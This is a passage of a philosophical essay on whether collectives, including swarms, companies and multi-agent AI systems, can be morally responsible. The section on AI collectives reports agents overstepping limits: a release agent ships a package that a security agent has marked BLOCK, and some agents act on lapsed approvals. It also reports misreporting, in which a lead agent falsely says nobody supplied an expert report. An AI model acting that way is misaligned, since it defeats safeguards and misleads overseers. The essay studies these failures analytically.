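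A colony can compare nests without any ant comparing them. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each ant either accepts a site and recruits to it, or rejects it and keeps searching. This simple rule is enough to reproduce the choices of real colonies. In *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017) explicitly link this behaviour to neurons, which can only fire or not. If the units have different thresholds for responding "yes", more of them will respond to the better option, and a majority will favour it. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik found that single ants can compare sites, but the colony's comparison does not depend on this ability.

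*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, by Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, describes the best-known recent experiment, in which ants and people each had to move a large T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the ants worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80, and the people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26. The people knew it was a puzzle, but the researchers misled the ants into treating the load as food. Some groups of people wore surgical masks and sunglasses, had to work without speech or gestures, and could hold the load only by handles that imitated an ant's grip.

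A single person did far better than a single ant, but ants improved greatly in large groups, while people who could not communicate did worse in groups than alone. Large groups of ants tended to keep going in one direction instead of repeating a mistake. Czaczkes (2025), in *Memory encoded in the interactions of ants*, regards this as a collective memory held in the pattern of the ants' interactions. If so, it is a clear case of a whole with a capacity that its parts do not supply.

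In the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, only the best groups of ants overlapped in performance with the slowest groups of people, so the experiment does not show that ants think better together than people do. When people could talk freely, a group did about as well as its average member. The experiment also used only one kind of puzzle, a kind that longhorn crazy ants, the species tested, solve whenever they drag a large insect home.

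### Solid and liquid brains

The ants carrying the load had no fixed places, and any of them could let go and wander off. Ricard Solé, Melanie Moses and Stephanie Forrest call such a system a liquid brain in *Liquid Brains, Solid Brains* (2019). In a solid brain, such as a human one, the parts stay in place and their connections persist, though the connections can grow stronger or weaker. In a liquid brain, such as an ant colony, the parts move, and each ant exchanges signals with whichever ants she meets. Solé, Moses and Forrest also count the immune system as liquid, since its cells travel around the body.

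The difference affects memory. A solid brain can store what it learns in its connections, but a colony must store information in individual insects, in things they leave behind, such as scent trails, or in a pattern of movement that lasts only as long as they keep it up. The balance of dances that led a swarm to its new home ends when the swarm takes off. If guilt requires attention to what one did, as Björnsson and Hess think, it is unclear what in a swarm could direct that attention.

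Still, having a solid brain does not make an animal responsible. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, wired in much the same way in every individual, and resenting it makes no more sense than resenting a swarm. Moving parts may not rule out responsibility either, if they can keep records and act on them. A group of AI agents that coordinate through shared messages is not quite a solid brain or a swarm, because the agents may come and go while their messages stay in place.

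### Why blaming a swarm makes no sense

A family may face a large bill to have a swarm of bees removed from its chimney, but it would be odd for the family to feel wronged by the bees. People have occasionally behaved as if insects could do wrong. According to E. P. Evans's 1906 history of animal trials, Franciscan friars in Brazil took a colony of termites to a church court in the early eighteenth century for eating their food and furniture. The termites' advocate argued that they had been there first. The court ordered the friars to set aside some land and the termites to move to it, and a friar read the order aloud at the mounds. The trial seems comic because the termites could not understand the complaint, the defence or the order.

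So colonies provide a counterexample:

1. A swarm chooses a nest in much the way that a brain chooses between alternatives.
2. A swarm is not morally responsible for its choice.
3. So choosing in this brain-like way is not sufficient for moral responsibility.

The monkeys that watched the dots are an equally good counterexample. They have the neural circuit itself, along with the rest of a large brain, and few people think they are morally responsible for anything. The swarm is especially relevant because it is a collective, so it directly challenges the inference that a group can be blamed because it has voting, competition or feedback.

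The ambitious version of the compositional argument requires a group to resemble persons in every respect that makes them responsible. The counterexample removes one piece of evidence that such a group is possible, but it does not refute the argument. Colonies show that a group can compare options even when no member does. However, comparing holes in trees requires far less than judging that it would be wrong to take one.

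A defender may reply that a swarm has the right structure and lacks only moral content. Its scouts assess how large and well protected a hollow is, but on this view the swarm would be making moral choices if the same dances and stop signals carried information about harm and fairness.

To test this, suppose a breeder selects bees for many generations until scouts dance only weakly for any hollow that smells of people. His swarms now leave most chimneys alone. The smell is evidence that a family would suffer, which matters morally, and it affects the choice through the same process as before. But if one of his swarms did settle in a chimney, the family would have no more reason to resent it than any other swarm. The smell lowers the site's attraction just as a draughty entrance would.

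The defender can fairly reply that a smell is not yet moral content, and that the swarm would have to represent taking the chimney as *wrong*. But the defender then gives up the claim that the structure is already right. A swarm compares sites only by how much support each receives. To treat a site as wrong to take, it would need to distinguish being wrong to take from being bad for bees, and be able to refuse the best available site because taking it would be wrong. It would also need some way to question how it ranks sites.

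Stop signals do not provide this, because a scout that butts a dancer is promoting a rival site. During the choice, the signals came overwhelmingly from supporters of the other site, and far fewer dancers received them when there was only one box. If the only hollow within reach is the family's chimney, nothing in the process gives a scout reason to object on the family's behalf. The five debt collectors' rule for choosing letters has the same defect.

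Other philosophers would give different reasons why a swarm isn't to blame for what it does. Baddorf could say that a swarm feels nothing as a whole, and Keshet that nothing means anything to it. The example can't show which explanation is right, because a swarm lacks moral judgment, language and, probably, feelings of its own. To tell the explanations apart, we would need a colony that has some of these capacities but not others.

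### Whether it matters that a colony is one thing

Perhaps blame doesn't work on colonies simply because a colony isn't a single thing that can be blamed. Two philosophers considered the unity of colonies in essays for *The Daily Ant*, a blog about ants. In *Mutualistic Anteractions*, Easwaran notes that people can give credit for the same event in several ways. When a scout finds honey in a pantry and lays a trail to it, we can say that she emptied the jar and used the other workers as tools, much as people say that Magellan sailed around the world, although he died on the way. We can also say that the workers used her to find the honey.

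He adds that it would be a mistake to criticise an ant for using others as mere tools, particularly since she cannot imagine how many others are involved in what she does. But he thinks people also have no idea how many others contribute to what they do. People are still responsible for a good deal, so this ignorance cannot be what excuses the ant.

In *Unity and Antnihilation*, Samuel contrasts two views of groups. On a reductive view, a group is only its members with their beliefs and actions. On a totalizing view, the group is itself an agent, and its members are like its organs. He thinks the choice between these views matters little for ants. Chemists treat molecules as individual things because it helps them do chemistry, and biologists can treat colonies as individual things for the same kind of reason.

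He thinks both views leave something out when applied to people, and he uses a promise as his example. Beliefs about each other's beliefs are not enough to join two people. But if the two are organs of one agent, there are no longer separate parties to make and receive the promise. He suggests that they need mutual recognition, in which each is aware of the other as someone with whom she is doing something. He tentatively doubts that ants are capable of it.

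If Samuel is right about ants, a colony is not a community in the way that a group of friends is, but that does not mean a colony could never be to blame. A person's neurons do not recognise one another either, yet she can make a promise and break it, as long as she can recognise the person she makes it to. Whether a colony could be to blame therefore depends less on whether it is one thing than on whether it could recognise anybody outside it. The termites, for example, did not recognise the friars.

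### Aunt Hillary

In a dialogue in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter imagined an ant colony, Aunt Hillary, who can hold a conversation. When the University of Bristol announced the research by Marshall and colleagues, it mentioned Hofstadter's work as a forerunner. Aunt Hillary's friend, an anteater, talks to her by drawing trails in the ground with a stick. The ants follow the trails and rearrange themselves, and he reads the new trails as her answer. No ant understands the conversation. Ants form teams, teams form larger teams, and only the patterns at the highest levels stand for anything. The ants are terrified of the anteater, who eats some of them, but Aunt Hillary enjoys his visits.

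Suppose Aunt Hillary promises the anteater that she will keep out of a neighbour's pantry, and the next day her ants empty his honey jar. For the neighbour's resentment to begin to make sense, she would have to have understood what she was promising and why the loss would matter to him. Her judgment would also have to govern her ants, so that they would have stayed away if she had decided to keep the promise. This second condition is unity of control, for which there are separate tests.

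The neighbour could check whether she responds to reasons by changing them. If he had thrown the jar out, she should feel free to take the honey, and if he needed it for a sick child, she should be more reluctant. If she took it because she thought it was rubbish, she should be able to offer that as an excuse, and withdraw the excuse when he shows her it is false. When he complains that she ranks jars only by sweetness, she should be able to consider whether that is a bad way to decide, and forage differently afterwards if she concludes that it is.

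The trails that form the colony's sentences might have no influence on the trails that lead to food. The colony could then apologise every evening for raiding the pantry and raid it again the next morning, so its conversation would be no evidence that it controlled what the ants did. The anteater might also be supplying the meaning himself, by reading sense into ants that were only following his stick. To rule that out, another reader who did not know what he had asked should be able to read the same answers from the trails.

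In Hofstadter's story, the same ants once made up a different colony, with a different character, until a flood scattered them and they later regrouped as Aunt Hillary. If the earlier colony had broken a promise, it would be unfair to blame Aunt Hillary for it, although every ant that took part might still be alive. That favours the defender of group responsibility, because the blame would belong to the organisation rather than its members.

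Real colonies give little reason to expect that trails add up to understanding, though a story can stipulate that they do. The most elaborate procedures known in colonies are simpler than one ant's navigation. Aunt Hillary shows what a functionalist would accept as a responsible colony. If she met all these conditions but felt nothing, Baddorf would still deny that she deserved the neighbour's anger.

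## Integration and unity of control in persons and groups

Aunt Hillary can be blamed for breaking her promise only if she was able to keep her ants out of the pantry. A woman usually has this kind of control over her own parts. If she is about to post a threatening letter and notices a receipt proving that the man owes nothing, her hand stops, because what she sees can affect what her hand does. One objection to the compositional argument is that a brain produces one agent because its parts share information and settle on one course of action, and most groups do neither. Most groups would then lack what turns neurons that are not responsible into a responsible person.

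"Unity" can mean at least four things here, and a group can have some of them without the others.

A group shares information to the extent that what one part learns is available to the other parts and affects what they do. A lifeboat crew shares information when everyone hears the same radio. A resistance network divided into cells deliberately avoids such sharing, so that a captured member can betray only the two or three people she knows. The network's leaders may still be able to call off an attack within a day.

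Carol Rovane calls a coherent set of commitments a rational point of view. In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), she argues that a person exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity, which means resolving conflicts among a body of beliefs and aims and acting on what they jointly support. She gives the example of a philosophy department that has to decide what its doctoral students must study. If the members simply vote and a student asks for a reason, the department can only tell her how the vote went. It can give her a reason if the members instead pool everything any of them thinks relevant and work out what it supports, even if no single member reasoned that way.

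Unity of control is the power to settle on one course of action and make the parts either follow it or stop. A rowing crew has it as long as the rowers obey the cox. A government in exile may have a constitution and a consistent foreign policy, but it lacks unity of control if no soldier or tax collector carries out its decisions.

Persistence means that the person or group people blame now is the same one that acted earlier. A university that cheated a student in 1990 still exists and can answer to her. Jurors hear the same evidence and argue until they agree on a verdict, but the jury then dissolves, so a man it wrongly convicted can reproach only the twelve former jurors.

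### How a brain shares information

Global workspace theory is an account of how information becomes available throughout a brain. Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others developed it into a theory about neurons. On this theory, many specialised processes run at once, such as recognising faces, reading words and planning movements, and people are unaware of most of them. The processes compete for access to a workspace with very limited capacity. The workspace broadcasts the winning process's information to the rest of the brain, so the person can talk about it, remember it or act on it. According to the theory, being conscious of something consists in this broadcasting.

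In a 2001 experiment, Dehaene and colleagues flashed words on a screen for a few hundredths of a second. When other shapes appeared immediately before and after a word, people said they had not seen it. The word still activated areas involved in reading, and people responded faster if it appeared again. When people could see the words, the activity was much stronger and spread to frontal and parietal regions. Global neuronal workspace theory remains disputed. Its supporters and supporters of integrated information theory helped design a large experiment, published in 2025, whose results contradicted predictions of both theories.

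Even if the theory is wrong about consciousness, it helps distinguish storing information from sharing it. The debt collectors' folder stores what each agent writes, but a note there has no effect on an agent that never reads it. Similarly, a company may circulate thousands of messages a day, yet its warning about the river may never reach the person who can close the valve.

Sharing information doesn't by itself produce a decision. A fire alarm reaches everybody in a building, and people may still run in opposite directions.

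### Why an agent has to be one

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard (1989) replies to Derek Parfit, who argued that a person's existence consists of nothing more than a brain, a body and a series of connected events. She accepts for the sake of argument that no deeper fact unites a person, and looks for a practical reason for unity instead. If the two halves of a woman's brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to her limbs, the two sides of her body would try to do different things and neither half would achieve anything. The woman has to resolve the conflict with a decision because she has to act and has only one body to act with.

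Korsgaard's other reason comes from what it is like to deliberate. A woman deciding whether to post a letter thinks of herself as choosing, for reasons, between her anger and her pity, rather than waiting to see which is stronger, and so she identifies with some way of choosing. Most of what she chooses also takes time. To pursue a career or a friendship, she has to treat the person who will carry on with it next year as herself, so acting already involves some persistence over time.

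Parfit compared a person to a nation, which is just its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Korsgaard thinks a state is a better comparison. People with a shared history and territory make themselves into a state by adopting a way of settling conflicts and making decisions, and by treating certain decisions as authoritative. She therefore accepts that there are "agents of different sizes", including companies.

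This helps the defender of group responsibility more than the objector. It explains why a mere population is not an agent, but it also makes unity something a group can achieve through its constitution. However, a human body forces its parts to cooperate more than a constitution does, because half a brain can't leave for another body the way half a country can secede.

Rovane disagrees with Korsgaard about how much a body contributes to an agent's unity. She points out that animals without our rational capacities coordinate their movements too, so having one body does not guarantee having one rational point of view. She thinks a single human being could contain several persons, and several human beings could together make up a single person. If she is right, a collective's lack of a body is no reason to deny that it is a unified agent.

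But a unified agent, such as the fox that hunts hens, need not be a moral one. In her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard tries to derive the moral law from the idea of action, which would connect unity with morality much more closely. In *Practical reason and the unity of agency* (2011), Garnett doubts two important steps in her argument. Without that derivation, passing every test of unity would show only that something is a single agent, and would leave open the questions about its moral judgment.

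### Patients with split brains

Surgeons have treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives what a person sees on the opposite side and mainly controls the hand on that side. The left hemisphere usually also controls speech. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical result. If the word "hot" appears on a patient's left and "dog" on his right, he says he saw only "dog", but when asked to draw with his left hand what he saw, he draws a fire, and he never reports a hot dog.

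*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers flashed a digit to the left of a patient called Joe. He guessed the digit aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to signal a higher or lower number, until he said the right one. Although this looks like a game between two players, Joe may have known the answer all along and had trouble saying it, in which case the pointing just helped him find the word.

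Outside the laboratory, these patients generally behave normally and say they feel unchanged. Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two of them and confirmed that they could not compare things on their left with things on their right. Yet the patients could report that something was there, and identify it far more often than by chance, wherever it appeared. They did this equally well by speaking and with either hand, even when the researchers counted only confident answers. According to Oxford University Press's (2017) summary of the team's interpretation, one agent controls the whole body, although what comes from each side remains separate.

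Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) reply that the hemispheres could be cueing each other, for instance through slight movements of the eyes or face, without any single agent in control. Yair Pinto and Lukas Volz later co-wrote a twelve-author review with de Haan and colleagues. They agreed that perception in these patients is largely split, that control of action seems largely unified under certain conditions, and that nobody yet knows whether there is one conscious agent or two.

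Elizabeth Schechter, another author of the review, argues in her book *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains* (2018) that these patients have two minds but are each one person. Reviewing the book, Godfrey-Smith singles out evidence from patients who used a finger of their left hand to write on the back of their right. They seemed to be passing on information that only the right hemisphere had received, and one experimenter had to tell a patient, "Don't write!" Godfrey-Smith accepts that there are probably sometimes two minds, but thinks Schechter should have considered more carefully whether a patient might have one mind in everyday life and two during experiments.

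Schechter argues that a split-brain patient is one person partly because of how the speaking hemisphere treats the other's actions. In a blog post about the book, Schechter notes that a patient may ask "Why did I do that?" about something the right hemisphere initiated, but never says that somebody else did it. If a patient's left hand posted a threatening letter, we would therefore have one person to question, although she might have a good excuse. This suggests that a responsible whole can contain more than one thinker. It doesn't follow that saying "I" on behalf of others is enough to make a group a responsible whole, since a company's spokeswoman can do that for colleagues she can't stop.

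The study by Bekir and colleagues also shows that a small remaining connection between the hemispheres can be enough for integration. One patient, BT, still had about a centimetre of his corpus callosum. The researchers expected him to share visual information between the hemispheres but to fail their tests of touch and language. He passed all of them, while three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery showed the usual deficits. BT is only one patient, and he had had almost six years to adapt before his first tests. Still, his case suggests that the number of connections, or of messages in a collective, is a poor measure of integration.

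### The octopus

An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, and most of them are in its arms. In 2001, Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's brain and one of its arms, and found that stimulating the arm could still make it reach out almost normally. The arm itself evidently controls the details of reaching.

But an octopus's arms are not eight separate agents. In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues trained octopuses to reach through a transparent maze for food they could see. The arm had to leave the water on the way, so it could not simply follow the taste of the food. Most of the animals learned to guide the arm by sight, using information it could not have obtained by itself.

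The octopus therefore shares less information between its parts than a person does, but has considerable unity of control. Similarly, a head office can let its branches decide how to do their work and keep control of them if it can still tell them where to stop.

### A company, a mob and a market

Companies are most unified in their commitments and their persistence over time. Björnsson and Hess imagine that Acme plans an environmentally responsible product. Acme would probably weaken its environmental aims if the product turned out to be ruinously expensive, and give them more prominence if it turned out to be popular. In doing so, it would adjust its aims to fit one another, as a rational point of view requires. A company also keeps its contracts and debts when employees leave. Its control over employees is less secure, because they can strike, and information in one department may never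 reach another.

A mob may share information very well, since everybody can hear the same shout. But Niels de Haan (2023), in *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, argues that it cannot have moral duties of its own, because it lacks the right control over changing its goals. A moral agent must be able to stop midway when it discovers that it is doing something wrong, and no one else can have the power to decide arbitrarily whether its goals change. For example, if a neuroscientist can block any change of mind John attempts, John's actions are not sufficiently up to him, even when the neuroscientist does not interfere.

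The members of an organised group are committed to a decision procedure that can replace one goal with another. A mob has only its goal to hold it together. If a mob is on its way to burn down a shop and some members learn that they have the wrong address, they can shout, persuade others or go home, but they have no procedure for turning it around. If a man with a megaphone can redirect the mob whenever he likes, he is the one in control. In either case, the individual rioters remain responsible for what they do.

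A market spreads information without having a goal. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin becoming scarce. The price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin, although hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. This coordinates people impressively well, but the market doesn't try to reconcile what buyers and sellers want, and it cannot decide to stop. The operator of an exchange can close it, but the operator is a company with rules and directors. A family priced out of its home may reasonably resent a landlord or a government, but not the housing market.

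### How unified are persons?

The objection to group responsibility assumes that persons are unified in a way that companies are not. Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991) challenges this assumption by denying that there is any place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer. In one illusion Dennett discusses, a red spot and then a green spot flash briefly in different places, and people see a single spot that moves and turns green about halfway across. The brain cannot have produced the green half of the movement before the green spot appeared, so the experience people report does not match the order in which the brain received the information. Dennett thinks many processes revise one another's results, with no final version that counts as what the person really experienced. He regards the self as something like the main character in a story that these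 processes produce.

In *Macrocognition* (2014), Bryce Huebner argues that individual minds are made up of specialised systems that coordinate by passing on their results, although none of them understands the whole. He concludes that a group whose members and tools coordinate in a similar way could have a mind too. He is cautious about which groups qualify, and warns against attributing a mind to a group that merely carries out the plans of the few powerful people who organised it.

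The navy crew that Edwin Hutchins studied in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) is a promising case of an integrated group. Some sailors take bearings on landmarks, others pass on and record the numbers, and another draws lines on a chart. The lines cross at the ship's position, which no sailor worked out alone. When the ship's gyrocompass failed on the way into harbour, the crew had to correct the bearings by hand, and gradually settled into a new way of dividing the arithmetic that nobody had planned.

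Dennett and Huebner argue convincingly that a responsible agent doesn't need a central part that knows everything, since persons have no such part. But this doesn't show that persons lack unity of control. However many processes contributed to the woman's decision, she either posts the letter or keeps it, and if she changes her mind, she usually moves both hands in line with the new decision. A group without a headquarters resembles a person in having no central part, but it still has to show that it can settle on one action and change course as a whole.

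### Rupert's doubts about group minds

In *Against Group Cognitive States* (2014) and earlier papers, Robert Rupert doubts that groups like the navy crew have minds. We can explain how the ship's position got onto the chart by what each sailor saw, believed and wrote down. Adding that the crew as a whole believed something does not seem to explain anything more. A mark on the chart represents a bearing, but that is because sailors made it and can read it.

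Rupert also sets a demanding standard for when a collection of parts is one mind. In *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind* (2009), he argues that a cognitive system is a lasting, integrated set of mechanisms that work together in varying combinations on a wide range of tasks. A woman uses her memory, eyesight and knowledge of language to read a chart, and combines them differently to cook a meal or apologise. The crew works together to find the ship's position, but does little else as a crew.

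List would point to cases like the debt firm's vote, in which the collective reaches a verdict that most members reject. Rupert can answer that the votes and the procedure completely explain the verdict. His argument is harder to apply where the members have no beliefs, as Keshet thinks is true of AI agents, because the members' minds cannot then explain what the collective does. A complete description of their computations might explain it, but List's reply about neurons would apply to that too. Rupert's requirement that a mind be able to do many kinds of things avoids this difficulty, and a collective built only to collect debts would probably not meet that requirement.

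### Does responsibility come in degrees?

Information sharing comes in degrees. So does unity of control, since even a healthy person sometimes eats a biscuit she had decided not to eat. If responsibility depends on both, we might expect every slightly organised group to be slightly responsible.

Niels de Haan resists this conclusion. Moral competence, the ability to understand moral reasons and control one's behaviour accordingly, comes in degrees, but he thinks an agent must reach a certain threshold to have moral duties at all. We treat two-year-olds, for example, as having no moral duties. An agent below the threshold is exempt, while one above it may still deserve less blame if she has less ability or faces a harder choice. This view is more plausible than one on which responsibility is entirely a matter of degree, although nobody can say exactly where the threshold lies. The law sets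 fixed ages because courts need a definite rule, even though children mature gradually.

A collective close to the threshold might also lack a definite number of agents. Godfrey-Smith discusses the possibility of partial unity, in which one experience occurs together with each of two others that do not occur together. There would then be no simple answer to how many minds a split-brain patient has. The same difficulty could arise about control in a collective if its purchasing and sales departments each obeyed the board but could not coordinate with each other. We might reasonably blame the collective for decisions the board could have stopped, and look for a smaller agent responsible for the others.

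Organisations can also cross the threshold much more easily than people can. De Haan (2023), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, considers a company that changes its own procedures so that it can no longer take moral reasons into account, and so seems to exempt itself from blame for whatever it does next. He argues that once the company regains this ability, we can blame it for the harm by tracing that harm back to its earlier decision, much as we blame a drunk driver for deciding to drink. He thinks a collective can always regain the ability, because people can reorganise it. But if outsiders replaced all its aims, rules and records in the process, it would be doubtful whether the resulting company was the one that made the decision.

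### Questions to ask about any collective

Each kind of unity leads to a question that we can ask about any collective, whatever its members are made of.

1. Does what one part finds out change what the others do? To answer this, give one part a fact that should affect the others and watch how they act. If the agent that looks up addresses learns that a debtor has died, the writing agent should stop composing letters to him. A record of messages is weaker evidence, because it shows what the agents sent but not whether it made any difference.

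2. Does the collective resolve conflicts among its commitments? Here the evidence is a series of decisions. Look for two that contradict each other, point this out, and see whether the collective revises one of them and applies the revision to later cases. A mission statement proves very little.

3. Can the collective stop its own parts once they have started? The best evidence is a case in which it reversed a decision midway and a part that would otherwise have continued stopped. It also matters whether any one member or outsider could have prevented the reversal. If an engineer has to switch the agents off, that is evidence of her control and not of theirs.

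4. Is the collective that people blame the one that acted? The answer depends on whether its aims, procedures and records have continued through changes of membership, and whether it still treats earlier promises and debts as its own. Keeping the same name is not enough, and neither is running new copies of the same software.

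## How far built and tested AI collectives are integrated

Researchers can study these questions more thoroughly in AI collectives than in companies or swarms, because they can record every message, replace one agent at a time and run the same task again. So far the results don't suggest anything much like a brain. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents had to work together, using models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, a software release, the security agent marked a malicious package with the message BLOCK, but the system had no way to enforce the message and the release agent shipped the package anyway.

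No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although agents occasionally reran calculations. The checks that worked were part of the procedure, such as a program that compared two results and rejected them if they differed.

This was a hard test because each agent worked for a different person or organisation and kept its own files, and in some tasks the agents had opposing interests. The researchers claim only that these failures occur, not how often. But Mert Cemri and colleagues found in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) that agents with a common employer fail in similar ways. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that they collected more than 1,600 records of runs on seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites figures from a set of more than 200 records, in which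 42 per cent of failures came from poor specifications, 37 per cent from agents working at cross purposes and 21 per cent from inadequate checking. *LumiMAS* (2025) explains that agents at cross purposes might withhold information that others need, ignore what another agent has told them, or restart a conversation and lose its context.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because even an organisation of very able people can fail if it is badly structured. The BLOCK message supports this conclusion, since a more capable security agent would have had no more power to stop the release.

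### A coordinator with helpers

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four team designs, giving every design the same tools, instructions and maximum amount of computation. In one design, a coordinator directs helpers that cannot contact one another. For a question about a company merger, the coordinator asks one helper to look at news and regulation, another to read the company's official filings and a third to assess the effect on the company's operations. Each helper searches and sends back a message. The coordinator combines the messages into an answer, which is the collective's action.

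Information is lost mainly when the helpers report to the coordinator. A helper may read a hundred pages and send back one paragraph, and the coordinator cannot ask about a missing detail it has no reason to suspect exists. A single agent keeps everything it has read in one history until it grows too long and the software cuts it. Whether the loss matters depends on the task, since the average change in success compared with a single agent varies from task to task.

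| Task | Agents with no contact | Debate among equals | Coordinator | Coordinator plus contact between helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +75% | +81% | +73% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% | −1% | −1% |
| Software repair | −15% | −5% | −3% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −42% | −50% | −39% |

The Minecraft tasks do not divide naturally into parts, as the financial questions do, because each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. In a team with a coordinator, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third did the crafting. Across all six sets of tasks, teams were on average 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. Teams tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of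 the time, so their advantage may shrink as models improve. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and that coordination overhead dominated in larger teams.

A coordinator also has to ask for information. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents with a full directory of the other agents often contacted none of them unless their instructions named a document that another agent held. In an antitrust case, the lead agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, although an agent it had never contacted had it. Lead agents also submitted their work before other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. One part's knowledge affects what the others do only if the coordinator passes it on, which it often fails to do.

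The coordinator is better placed to resolve conflicts because it receives the reports that contradict each other. It is also better placed to prevent the final action if no other agent can submit the work. Stopping a helper midway is harder. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent that had to wait for its helpers to finish and could not steer them in the meantime. If one helper in a debt-collecting system like this learned that the debtor had died, another would keep writing a letter to him, though the lead could still decide not to send it.

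Anthropic's lead agent saved its plan outside its context window, because the software would cut the text there if it grew too long. After a restart, a new lead agent could continue from such a plan, but it would lose any findings that helpers had not reported or saved, and any unwritten reasons the old lead had for rejecting an option.

### Debate and voting among equals

Suppose three agents have to decide whether the pensioner is the man who borrowed the money. Each reads the file and gives an answer with reasons. Each then reads the other two answers and may revise its own. After a fixed number of rounds, a program takes the majority's answer and either sends a letter through the mail program or closes the case.

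Every agent can read every other agent's reasons, so less information is lost in transmission than with a coordinator, but some can still be lost when agents revise their answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one case in which criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view, and another in which agents that had to agree settled near the midpoint of their estimates. These are single cases, so they show only that this can happen. If one agent puts the chance that the pensioner is the debtor at 10 per cent and another puts it at 90, agreeing on 50 doesn't resolve the conflict, because it doesn't explain why they disagreed.

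Agents in a debate pool their reasons, as the members of Rovane's philosophy department could, only if they respond to the reasons rather than to the fact that others disagree. An experimenter could test this by giving one agent a receipt proving that the pensioner owes nothing and seeing whether the others change their minds. In another run, the agent would make the same claim without the receipt, and the others should be harder to persuade.

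In the design where agents had no contact, nobody corrected their mistakes, because the final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Kim and colleagues report that errors were amplified 17.2 times in this design, 7.8 times in debate and 4.4 times with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the length of the agents' records. The teams' rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The amplification figures also did not predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of coordination.

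A vote produces one decision, but it doesn't give the voters control over what happens next. If an agent notices a mistake after the mail program has received its order, it can stop the letter only if the procedure allows another vote and the mail program acts on the result. After a restart, new agents can follow the same procedure and read the old debate if someone has saved it. If the system saved only the verdict, they will have the decision to write to the pensioner but no grounds for reconsidering it.

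### Shared memory without a coordinator

More than two million AI agents have used MoltBook, a social network where agents read one another's posts and decide for themselves whether to reply. Each agent has its own memory. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed disguised agents on the network to find out what such a population can do together.

In one test, ordinary agents could combine information scattered across a discussion, but they seldom tried. The researchers set 103 problems. In one, a disguised agent's post asked how many points a girl called Ara had scored in four years of basketball, and comments from other disguised agents said that she played 40 games a year and scored 21 points a game. An ordinary agent that came across the discussion had to read the post and the comments, multiply 4 by 40 by 21, and post 3,360. No ordinary agent replied to 93 of the problems.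 The other ten received 12 attempts, 11 of them correct.

They did little better at counting. Fifty posts each gave a starting number and a rule, such as counting in twos, and the next agent only had to write the next number. Thirty-five posts received no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the others continued the sequence correctly. The researchers also posted 2,158 very hard exam questions, of which 35 received comments. The discussion as a whole reached the right answer to three of those 35, while one model working alone answered five correctly and another answered seven.

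The MoltBook results show that two million agents can have access to the same information without it affecting what most of them do. But the agents had no common job, so ignoring a stranger's task was hardly a failure of teamwork. The results also don't rule out close coordination through a shared board, which OpenAI's agents achieved in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

Simple encounters can still produce order, as they do in a swarm. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli paired agents at random, typically in populations of 24. Each agent chose a name from a list, often of ten, and both earned a reward if their choices matched. An agent could remember only its own recent encounters and did not know it belonged to a population. The populations nevertheless settled on a shared name.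 Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had no initial preference, so the bias came from the interaction.

The agents had formed a naming convention, but they had no way to decide on a new name and make every agent use it. A stubborn minority could replace the convention if it was large enough, but only by influencing the other agents.

An agent in a collective with shared memory can write "stop" in the shared folder, but the others will stop only if they read the note and act on it. An outsider who controls the folder can lock it, which is a more effective way to stop the agents, but the collective is then not stopping itself. Shared memory helps most after a restart, because the folder remains when every agent has gone. However, it may preserve an instruction without its justification. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe agents that acted on lapsed approvals, and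 records that no longer showed who had authorised an action. A collective that inherits such records can repeat its earlier actions without being able to answer for them.

### Is the group more than its members?

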